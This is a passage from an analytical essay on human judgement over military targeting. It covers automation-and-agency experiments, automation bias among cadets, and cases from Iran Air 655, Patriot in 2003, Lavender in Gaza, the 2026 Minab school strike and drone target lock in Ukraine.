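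The third version is the closest to the position of an officer who approves nominated targets. The aircraft turned only when the participant pressed the button, but participants felt less responsible for the turn than when they had chosen or set the heading themselves.

Both measures fell at every step, and the decline is often described as gradual. But the four versions are only ranked, so one step could still have been a sharp drop. The last step also changed the task, because participants in the fully automatic version had no button to press and timed the delay from a green light instead. Automation had no effect on time estimates at the shortest delay.

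A steady decline in ratings may partly come from how people answer questions. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, warn that participants who notice several experimental conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if they feel much the same in all of them. The time estimates here offer some protection against this, since participants would find them harder to adjust deliberately. But researchers disagree about how far ratings and time estimates capture the same thing, and the two diverge in some other experiments.

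Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) got a very different result in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a bar at the centre of a moving target. The computer secretly reduced their errors by a fixed percentage. With 90% automation, a participant whose joystick was 100 pixels off target saw the bar miss by 10. With full automation, the bar followed the target perfectly whatever the participant did. After each trial of about 17 seconds, participants rated their control and their performance from 1 to 7.

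The first experiment included milder assistance and also conditions in which the computer made errors larger. Participants felt more in control with 33% automation than with none, and less in control when the computer did everything. The second experiment looked more closely at the top of the scale:

| Automation | Felt control compared with manual | Rated performance compared with manual |
|---|---|---|
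| 80% | No clear difference | Higher |
| 85% | No clear difference | Higher |
| 90% | No clear difference | Higher |
| 95% | Lower | Higher |
| 100% | Lower still | Highest |

This is better evidence of a sharp drop than the critical boundary, because the scale has units. The drop also doesn't depend on whether we measure changes in percentage points or proportions. Raising automation from 80% to 90% halves the share of the participant's error that reaches the screen, from 20% to 10%, and the ratings stayed the same. Raising it to 95% halves that share again, to 5%, but the ratings fell. At a tipping point, the loss would be hard to reverse. There is no sign of that here, since each participant met the conditions in random order within about 20 minutes.

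The drop was in how much control participants felt they had, however. Their actual influence on the bar shrank in proportion to the automation, with no break at 90%. Their steering also seems to have got worse as assistance increased. Ueda and colleagues recorded where the joystick alone would have put the bar, and this invisible position was further from the target at higher levels of automation. With 90% automation, people felt as much in control as when they did all the work, although the bar would have ended up well off target if the assistance had suddenly stopped.

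### Why people can feel in control of very little

The two experiments divided the work differently. In Berberian and colleagues' experiment, the machine took over whole steps, so participants had less and less to do. In the joystick task, participants kept moving the joystick throughout, and the bar usually went roughly where they meant it to go. A common explanation of the sense of agency is that the brain compares the result it expects from an action with the actual result. Up to 90% automation, the two may have been close enough for participants to take credit for the result. At 95%, the bar may have followed the target too well for them to believe they were controlling it.

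Participants in the cockpit also knew about the automation, because the display showed the heading the machine had chosen, whereas nobody told the joystick participants they were getting help. But concealment can't be the whole explanation, because in an earlier experiment cited by Ueda and colleagues, computer assistance increased people's felt control even when the experimenters told them about it. Success also seems to increase felt control. In a similar game, people moving a dot towards a goal felt more in control when the computer ignored their wrong commands than when it obeyed all of them.

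People can feel some control over movements they don't make. Wen and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants heard instructions describing another person's movements, then watched the movements and felt partly responsible for them. An officer who reads a strike plan and then watches a drone carry it out might have a similar experience, even if the officer had no part in the plan and couldn't stop the strike.

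An officer who approves targets from a list is more like the cockpit participants, because the machine's contribution is visible and approval is a single, separate step. A pilot who steers a drone while software corrects the course is more like the joystick participants. As automation increases, the officer's felt control might therefore decline earlier than the pilot's, even if the machine determined the same share of the outcome in both cases.

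Ueda and colleagues doubt that 90% automation is a general limit. They suggest that people steering a tanker, which responds slowly and unpredictably, might still feel in control at even higher levels because they would find it harder to tell the machine's corrections from their own. They also propose that a small contribution by the operator may be enough to preserve the sense of agency while the machine provides nearly all the accuracy. This would help designers make tools comfortable to use, but with a weapon, operators could sincerely report being in control when they determined almost nothing.

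Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, say that illusions of control are common when people work with automated systems. They say these illusions might help keep operators engaged, but this benefit has to be weighed against the ethical problem of deceiving them. They cite evidence that people pay more attention to events they feel they control, and that the brain activity associated with monitoring one's actions weakens as the sense of agency declines. They suggest this could help explain why operators of highly automated systems miss failures, but say the link needs more research.

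Operators can also look engaged and still fail to intervene. In a driving experiment that Wen and colleagues describe, reminders from the car kept drivers' hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, but the drivers still failed to stop it from hitting an obstacle. Similarly, an army could get its officers to look at every image without improving their reactions.

### People who give and obey orders

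Soldiers have always acted under orders, so comparing an operator with someone who acts entirely freely sets the human baseline too high. Experiments by the psychologist Emilie Caspar and colleagues suggest that orders weaken the sense of agency even without automation. According to Pagliari and colleagues' summary, people felt less agency when ordered to act than when they chose freely, and those who gave the orders felt less agency than when they acted themselves.

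Everyone in a chain of command may feel less than fully responsible for an attack, because the person who decides on it is not the one who fires. If software then takes over the choice of target, the operator's sense of agency may fall by less than it would for someone who had been free to choose, because following orders had already reduced it. To find out what automation adds, researchers should compare officers following a machine's recommendation with officers following a human superior's order.

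In another experiment that Pagliari and colleagues review, participants felt most in control when they had the largest number of actions to choose from, less with an intermediate number and least with only one. The change across these three conditions was gradual. Software that shows an officer one nominated target and an "approve" button might therefore weaken the sense of agency more than software that shows several possible targets and lets the officer choose.

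This evidence partly supports Sparrow and Henschke's suggestion that a machine's advice could acquire the psychological force of an order. Orders from humans reduce people's sense of agency, but this research doesn't show that software recommendations do the same. The experiments also measure how much agency people feel, not their power to refuse.

### Accepting wrong advice

Even an operator with the power to refuse and a strong sense of agency may accept a bad recommendation. Automation bias can mean acting on wrong advice or failing to act because the machine gave no warning. People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's good advice, and either mistake can be deadly. Steele and Heinze use the destruction of Iran Air 655 to illustrate how a computer can distance a crew from the decision to fire. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human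 in Judgment?*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from it. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries. The public data came from an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults from the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea and the cities of China and Russia. To make the comparison with cadets fairer, Kahn and colleagues kept only people aged 25 or younger who had attended university. In the full group of 9,000, deference depended on how much people knew about AI, but those who knew more did not always defer less. The pattern resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little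 about a subject are overconfident and those who know more judge better.

All participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly obscured aircraft. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, described as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The experimenters made the advice wrong half the time.

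The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice for themselves.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

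The last row is about twice the third because it excludes rounds in which the AI was right. By either measure, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to be led into a mistake by the AI's advice. They also deferred to the AI about as often as to a human analyst, so most of their deference was to advice in general rather than to machines.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI probably explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The practice scores suggest another explanation. With two possible answers, 52% is hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Douer and Meyer's model implies that such a person should determine little of the outcome. The cadets could see for themselves that some of the advice was wrong. The gap remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, but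 five rounds measure skill only roughly.

The same analysis found no significant link between people's background in AI and their tendency to follow wrong advice. This counts against the idea that AI education protected the cadets, although an analysis that looks for a steady rise or fall could miss a pattern that rises and then falls, like the one Horowitz and Kahn found. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were 72% male and the public sample 43%, all the cadets attended one American institution, and the two surveys were three years apart.

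The figures for rejecting correct advice are probably too high. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have had about 524 such rounds. The analysis includes 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer. Since Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching to it, a cadet who gave the right answer and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice. They acknowledge that some people may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust. But the nearly equal rates of 45% and 44% don't establish that cadets and the public distrust machines equally.

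Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the matched public sample. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Officers should trust a tested system more than an untested one, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was correct. An army could therefore make its officers more deferential by assuring them that the software works, even if it doesn't.

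Deference might be stronger with a real system, because the AI in the experiment was wrong half the time and participants didn't use it long enough to come to rely on it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people accept more wrong advice from automation that is consistently very accurate than from automation whose accuracy varies. If this also holds for targeting systems, improving one could reduce the number of bad recommendations while making officers less likely to catch those that remain.

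Suppose software makes 100 errors in every 1,000 target nominations and officers catch 60 of them, leaving 40. A better version makes 20 errors, but the officers have grown used to it being right and catch only five, leaving 15. Fewer wrong targets get through, even though the share of errors the officers catch has fallen from 60% to 25%. An army that counted only the wrong targets that got through would see an improvement and miss the loss of informed judgement.

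None of this establishes whether deference rises steadily with automation or jumps at some point. Every participant worked with the same degree of automation, in which the person answered first, a machine advised and the person then decided. The adviser was described in only two ways, and two levels of apparent reliability are too few to show whether deference jumps between them or rises steadily. Answering first may also have made participants less likely to defer, because people who have committed themselves to an answer have something to defend. Officers who first see a vehicle with the software's label already on it have no such earlier answer.

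Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Cadets are a reasonable stand-in for junior officers but not for experienced analysts, and no lives depended on their answers. The cadets were cautious in their attitudes as well as their behaviour. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, whereas the public clearly tended to agree. Earlier surveys similarly found that some military personnel trust AI in principle but are conservative about its use. It is much less certain that this caution would last through months of working with accurate software.

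An organisation could also produce deference in people who have no such bias. Kahn and colleagues note that military procedures might instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, and they suggest testing this with teams. Such a rule could raise deference suddenly, and experiments on individuals who are free to disagree would not predict that jump.

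## Wars in which people approved targets chosen by machines

Experiments can't reproduce the orders, deadlines and fear that shape decisions in a war. The cases below run from an attack by a warship in 1988 to the American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026. In all of them, people had formal authority over the attacks, and observers have disagreed about whether to blame the machines, the people who used them or the orders those people received.

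### An airliner that the computer tracked correctly

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Steele and Heinze write that the ship's Aegis computer misidentified the airliner as an F-14 fighter, and that the crew trusted the computer over their own judgement.

The US Navy's investigation, which Fogarty (1988) led and reported in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, contradicts this. He had the ship's data tapes, which recorded what Aegis tracked and which buttons the operators pressed. According to the tapes, the airliner climbed steadily inside its air corridor from take-off until the missiles hit it. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis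 as able to identify an aircraft's type.

A crew member labelled the airliner an F-14. Soon after it took off, the ship's identification supervisor used a device that reads aircraft's identification signals, and it briefly picked up a code that the navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner never sent that code. The device read signals from a set distance until its operator changed the setting by hand, and the supervisor had set it to the distance of the airport at Bandar Abbas, which the Iranian air force also used. A military aircraft on the ground there probably sent the signal. The supervisor announced an F-14, and only one officer suggested it might be a commercial flight.

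Kahn and colleagues' version, in which the crew rejected a correct identification, doesn't match the investigation's findings either. Aegis gave the crew the aircraft's correct height, speed and course, and the crew had to work out what the aircraft was. The system's design still contributed to the disaster, because the identification device did not follow the aircraft automatically and the large screens the captain watched could not show altitude as it changed.

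In the final minute or so, one operator repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the operator's console showed it climbing. A medical team suggested that the operator was already convinced that an F-14 was attacking and had misread the evidence to fit that belief. The captain's adviser on air threats had the same information on his console but did not check it. He testified that he was reacting to people he knew to be reliable. This is almost the reverse of automation bias, since he trusted his colleagues instead of checking a console that was correct.

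The ship detected the aircraft about seven minutes before Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. Rogers had known about it for around four of those minutes, while he was also fighting Iranian gunboats and dealing with a jammed gun. Once the aircraft came within ten miles, he had less than a minute to decide. He still exercised some independent judgement. His adviser had wanted to fire at 20 miles, but Rogers waited because the ship had not detected the electronic emissions he expected from an attacker.

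Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude report mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because the aircraft was approaching during a battle and did not answer repeated warnings. The crew had classed the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone mentioned an F-14, and Crowe doubted that they would have treated it differently without the F-14 label. If he was right, reading the console correctly would not have saved the airliner, but a different rule for unidentified aircraft might have.

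The navy had an interest in clearing both its crew and an expensive weapon, but the tapes also embarrassed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the investigation had contradicted Crowe's first public statements that the aircraft was diving and outside its usual corridor. The newspaper's *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster* reported that a radar component on the *Vincennes* had worked poorly for at least 16 days about a month earlier. That is a fair reason to suspect the radar, but information from another American ship, the *Sides*, supported the *Vincennes*'s recordings from the day of the shootdown.

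### Patriot and a minute to decide

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The software had misidentified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Both would suit a heavy missile attack, when crews have little time to consider each target. But in 30 days of war, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

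Those numbers help explain why trusting the software was dangerous. Patriot fired at eleven targets, of which nine were missiles and two were friendly aircraft. That was only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, but it was 18% of the targets. A crew could be right that the software almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile, and still have nearly a one-in-five chance of shooting at an ally whenever it fired. Two incidents are too few to give a precise rate, but any small error rate has this effect when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles.

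According to the British defence ministry's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They believed it was a missile coming for them, and the aircraft did not respond to their electronic request for identification. Their battery also lacked the communication links that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. The crew were fully trained, but their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms.

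The crew whose battery shot down the F/A-18 had even less of a decision to make. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the battery was in automatic mode, with its launchers on standby as a safeguard. When a headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, the system fired without a separate order to shoot. People still had formal authority, but they exercised it by readying the launchers, and they may not have fully considered what that would do.

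The board began with the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft, which had already performed badly in many exercises. It also found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with poor connections to other sensors. The board did call for more operator control, and SpaceNews summarised it as finding that Patriot had too much autonomy. But more control would not have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado much if they still had only a minute and no other source of information.

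John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the incidents for the army and returned to them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He blamed designers and users who had automated tasks without considering the effects on operators, and training that relied on routine drills. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but neither the software nor the crews' training had dealt with the problem properly. Hawley warned that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. By this account, decisions about software and training had removed informed judgement years before the war, although the moment of firing is easier to investigate.

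In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air defence systems around the world, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that militaries automated one task after another over several decades, usually to cope with faster aircraft and missiles. Operators gradually went from controlling the systems to supervising them, and often lacked the knowledge, information or time to question the systems' recommendations. Governments never had to agree that this role was acceptable; Bode and Watts think repeated practice made it seem normal.

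Bode and Watts's argument explains how a large change in human control could happen without anyone noticing a threshold. It fits Patriot better than the *Vincennes*, where the machine's tracking was right and the crew misread it. Bode and Watts also rely on well-known failures, which can show how operators lose control but not how often they do. Nobody has published the number of times Patriot crews rejected a classification in 2003. The crews may have caught most of the software's errors and missed two, or accepted almost everything it proposed.

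### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Most of what the public knows about Israel's targeting software in Gaza comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham's reporting for the magazines *+972* and *Local Call*. A system called the Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Another, Lavender, rated almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender to Abraham for an article published in April 2024, and said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

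According to the officers, the army at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the names it produced and found that about 90% were correct. Commanders then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day. Officers mainly checked that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

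That check would catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police, relatives of militants, or people who shared a militant's name. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The rate is uncertain. A sample of 300 names with 10% errors would be consistent with a true rate between roughly 7% and 13%, and the officers said the army kept changing its definition of a Hamas operative.

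The officer's figures suggest that reviews took 20 seconds because the rules required officers to confirm very little, rather than because officers were overloaded, as in the earlier model of a headquarters with too many nominations. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. The officer may have had many other duties, but could probably have spent longer on each target if the army had required it.

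The army had also changed whom it was willing to kill and how many civilians it would kill with them. The officers said that in earlier wars it had attacked only senior commanders in their homes. In October 2023 it allowed such attacks on any member of Hamas's armed wing. For a time it accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior member, and more than 100 in attacks on some senior commanders.

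Analysts can list a few dozen commanders without software, but they couldn't have compiled tens of thousands of names quickly by hand. By this account, the decision to target all members came first and created the need for Lavender, which made the decision possible to carry out. Software had increased the supply of targets even before this war. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that analysts once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas a newer system had produced 100 a day during the fighting in 2021. Forces attacked half of them. Some of the others may have gone unattacked for lack of aircraft or time, so this doesn't mean that people rejected half the targets.

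The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to check that it met the legal requirements.

This dispute is partly about words, since software that ranks people by their likely membership of Hamas could be called a database. But the two sides also disagree about whether analysts examined the evidence for each person. The six officers' consistent accounts are fairly strong evidence about their own units, but they can't establish what happened across the army. The military has not released records that would.

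Later reports repeat these claims but add little evidence. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that operators in Gaza approved strikes in "mere seconds". Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, attributes the admission of poor vetting to the Israeli military, but in the *+972* article that Gault links to, anonymous officers made the admission and the military rejected it.

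### The war on Iran and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, and suggested which unit should strike a target and with what weapon. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, supplied some of Maven's information.

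The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that Maven had also generated and prioritised targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people still made the final decisions about what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* includes both statements, which are compatible. Much less is public about what Israel's systems did in this war.

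US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the two countries said they had struck 4,000 in four days, more, Hehir notes, than the campaign against Islamic State struck in its first six months. By Hudson's count, Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes. A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but officers could spend longer than that on each target because they could review many at once and had prepared some long before the war.

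The strikes on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, among other places. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and Iranian state media gave a higher figure. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike on the school. Central Command had created the target's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, 2026) reports that satellite images show a fence separating the school from the base by 2016, and dozens of people, apparently playing, in the school's courtyard in December 2025.

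Bloomberg published a fuller reconstruction in September, based on accounts from more than two dozen current and former officials. According to the summary in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, some American analysts had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. Officials also blamed cuts to teams that protect civilians, and the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets.

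The same officials said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on AI, expecting Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The company has since built tools to check for such inconsistencies.

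The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) gives an almost opposite account. Three people told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts. Both accounts could be true if senior officials waived the recheck while other staff assumed that Maven had done it. But they imply different remedies, because the first describes people who trusted the software too much and the second describes people who disregarded its alerts.

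Semafor's sources blamed human error rather than AI. According to Semafor, people who reviewed the target with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. Reviewing the target for half an hour instead of 20 seconds would therefore have helped only if the officers had used the extra time to find other evidence.

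Nobody has established that an AI system selected the school, and NDTV's headline claims more than its article does. The Pentagon had not published its findings by October, when officials planned to hold them until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It had still given no official cause in late November, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru in *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in another strike. That finding concerns legal responsibility and doesn't settle how much the software contributed.

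### Gradual decline or a change of orders

| | What the machine supplied | Time to decide | What the approver could check it against | Known refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | An accurate track, with no aircraft type | About 4 minutes, under 1 at the end | Radio warnings, electronic emissions, crew reports | Captain declined to fire at 20 miles |
| Patriot and the Tornado | A wrong classification | About 1 minute | Very little | Not published |
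| Lavender | Names of suspected militants | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account | Mainly the target's sex | Not published |
| Minab | Combined intelligence; role in selecting the school unknown | Unknown | Old images and records; newer evidence existed elsewhere | Not published |

The change in Gaza looks the most abrupt. If the officers are right, scrutiny fell when commanders approved the use of Lavender's lists. That would be a sharp drop in informed judgement, but it followed an order and didn't require more autonomous software. Analysts could have kept investigating the names the same program suggested. The drop also needn't be a tipping point, since another order could have restored the checks as long as the army still had people to do them.

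In the first weeks of the war, the army widened its definition of a target, accepted more civilian deaths and relaxed the checks on Lavender's output. It is hard to say which of these orders mattered most. Stricter checks and more overrides might have spared many of the people whom Lavender marked by mistake, but they would not have protected the families of correctly identified militants, because the army's rules on civilian deaths allowed it to kill relatives in strikes on the militants.

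The Patriot case fits a gradual decline in human agency better than a tipping point. The army had designed and trained for mass missile attacks over many years, then used much the same arrangements in a sky full of friendly aircraft. A level of scrutiny that might have been adequate against a mass missile attack became dangerous in March 2003 because the conditions had changed, not because operators had suddenly become less careful.

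The Minab strike seems to have resulted from both long neglect and sudden pressure. The database entry had been wrong for about a decade, but it led to no deaths until a war began in which the United States wanted to strike a thousand places in a day. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplifies such existing failures by changing the conditions in which officers make judgements. This is plausible because software that assembles targets faster will also carry old mistakes into target lists faster. But an army could have used the same software to look for old entries before the war, as Palantir's new tools do.

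*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people, is an even closer parallel and shows that out-of-date records can cause a disaster without modern AI. By the American account, officials had meant to hit a Yugoslav military procurement office, and their databases still gave the embassy's old address.

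These comparisons can't establish whether AI makes such errors more or less common, because that requires the number of strikes as well as the number of mistakes. Suppose a headquarters makes two serious errors in 100 strikes without targeting software, and ten in 1,000 with it. The error rate has halved, but five times as many attacks have gone wrong. Critics could correctly cite the higher total while the army correctly cites the lower rate. The public doesn't have the total or the rate for the wars described here.

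A fair test of the software's effect would compare similar headquarters with and without it, under the same orders and against the same enemy, but this is almost never possible in war. The known cases are also a misleading sample, because investigators and journalists study the attacks that kill children or allies and seldom hear about an officer who found a mistake in a proposed target and rejected it.

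Armies may not always keep the relevant logs, and any that exist are secret. According to Hehir, when journalists asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used. Without a record of whether it was used, nobody can know how often officers rejected what the software proposed. The 1988 tapes from the *Vincennes* still show the public what operators saw and did in more detail than anything released about Gaza or Iran.

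## Weapons that complete an attack without their operator

The officers who approved targets in Gaza and Iran could still refuse one before anybody fired at it. With other weapons, the operator's last chance to change the result comes before the weapon has reached its target, or even found one. Drones in Ukraine have drawn attention to the time between that last chance and the strike, but it is longer with some much older weapons.

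### Mines, torpedoes and automatic guns

A soldier who buries a pressure mine chooses the spot and the weight that will set it off. Nobody makes any further decision, and the mine may kill a farmer thirty years after the war.

With some mines, a person makes the last decision. Navies have laid sea mines that a crew on shore could switch off to let friendly ships through. Russian forces now use "sleeper" drones, which lie in ambush along Ukrainian supply routes until a potential target approaches, according to ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. They resemble mines, but a fibre-optic cable connects each drone to a pilot, who can look at an approaching lorry and let it pass.

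Torpedoes that steer towards sound came into use in 1943. A submarine crew chose a ship and fired, but the torpedo followed the strongest propeller noise it detected, which might come from a different ship. German crews had orders to dive and go quiet after firing, in case the torpedo steered towards their own submarine.

In the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi missile flew towards the American battleship *Missouri*, which released a cloud of metal strips to confuse it. The crew of the frigate *Jarrett*, two or three miles away, had set their ship's Phalanx gun to pick targets automatically. The gun locked on to the cloud and fired, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*, though nobody was hurt. The *Jarrett*'s crew could have switched the gun off, but they would have had to notice the mistake during a short burst of fire, so their last useful decision was to put the gun in automatic mode.

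Such weapons compare sensor readings with a stored description, which the Red Cross calls a "target profile". Jaura (2026) notes in *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control* that missile defences usually have a clearly defined military target and fairly controlled surroundings. Even so, a cloud of metal strips matched the profile of a threat.

Weapons that search an area for targets are also decades old. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, can circle for hours until it detects an enemy radar, then dive on it.

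### How a drone keeps to a locked target

Most attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. A jammer drowns out the pilot's signal by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so the noise gets stronger relative to the pilot's signal as the drone approaches the jammer. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres from it, the noise reaching the drone is 400 times stronger than the pilot's signal. The link therefore tends to fail near the target, when the pilot most needs it.

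Satellite links can fail too. The Hornet, an American-made attack drone, sometimes loses its Starlink connection in steep dives, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst in Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment. The news agency UNIAN reported his comments, which he made to Business Insider.

With target lock, the operator chooses the target before the link fails by marking an object on the screen. In a simple version, the software then finds the same patch of the picture in each new frame and steers to keep it centred. It doesn't need to distinguish a tank from a bus, because the operator has already done so.

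VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes one such attack near the village of Borysivka, where a Russian drone crew appeared to be using abandoned warehouses. Jamming had already prevented two Ukrainian pilots from hitting the site with ordinary drones. A third pilot, call sign Lipa, flew a semi-autonomous quadcopter called a Bumblebee. The navigator, Bober, confirmed the building by comparing the camera image with a digital map. Lipa locked the target and flipped a switch to hand control to the drone, which dived, lost its connection near the ground and hit the outer wall. Another drone filmed the attack. Nobody knows whether it injured anyone.

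Lipa and Bober chose the building and confirmed it themselves, but they could not have called the drone off if a civilian had walked out after the link failed. McAuliffe writes in *Lethal algorithms* that one Ukrainian guidance package takes over for the last 500 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in 18 seconds.

The operator may keep control for longer if the radio link survives. Operators of some of Ukraine's interceptor drones choose the target, order the strike and can cancel it at any time, according to a Ukrainian government platform cited in *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The same guidance software could therefore leave an operator in control until impact or with no control after the lock, depending on radio conditions.

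A fibre-optic cable lets a pilot steer a drone until impact despite jamming. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that Russia took this simpler approach and that it worked far better than AI targeting. Bohdan, a Ukrainian serviceman whose unit had tested AI targeting, called it "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. But a cable adds weight and limits range, so it would be impractical for a drone like the Hornet, which can fly more than 200 kilometres.

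### How many drones, and how often they hit

Nobody has published reliable totals for each function. McAuliffe says reports suggest that drones with AI guidance are a small percentage of the millions both sides have used. But they have spread quickly. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that short-range FPV drones began to receive AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, and medium-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

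The best figure for 2026 is for the Hornet, a loitering munition. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, that Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them in about three months and that most of their strikes used AI guidance and targeting. At that rate, Ukraine would use about 40,000 a year, equal to about 1% of the 4.5 million FPV drones it produced in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. However, nobody has published how many of those FPV drones have target lock.

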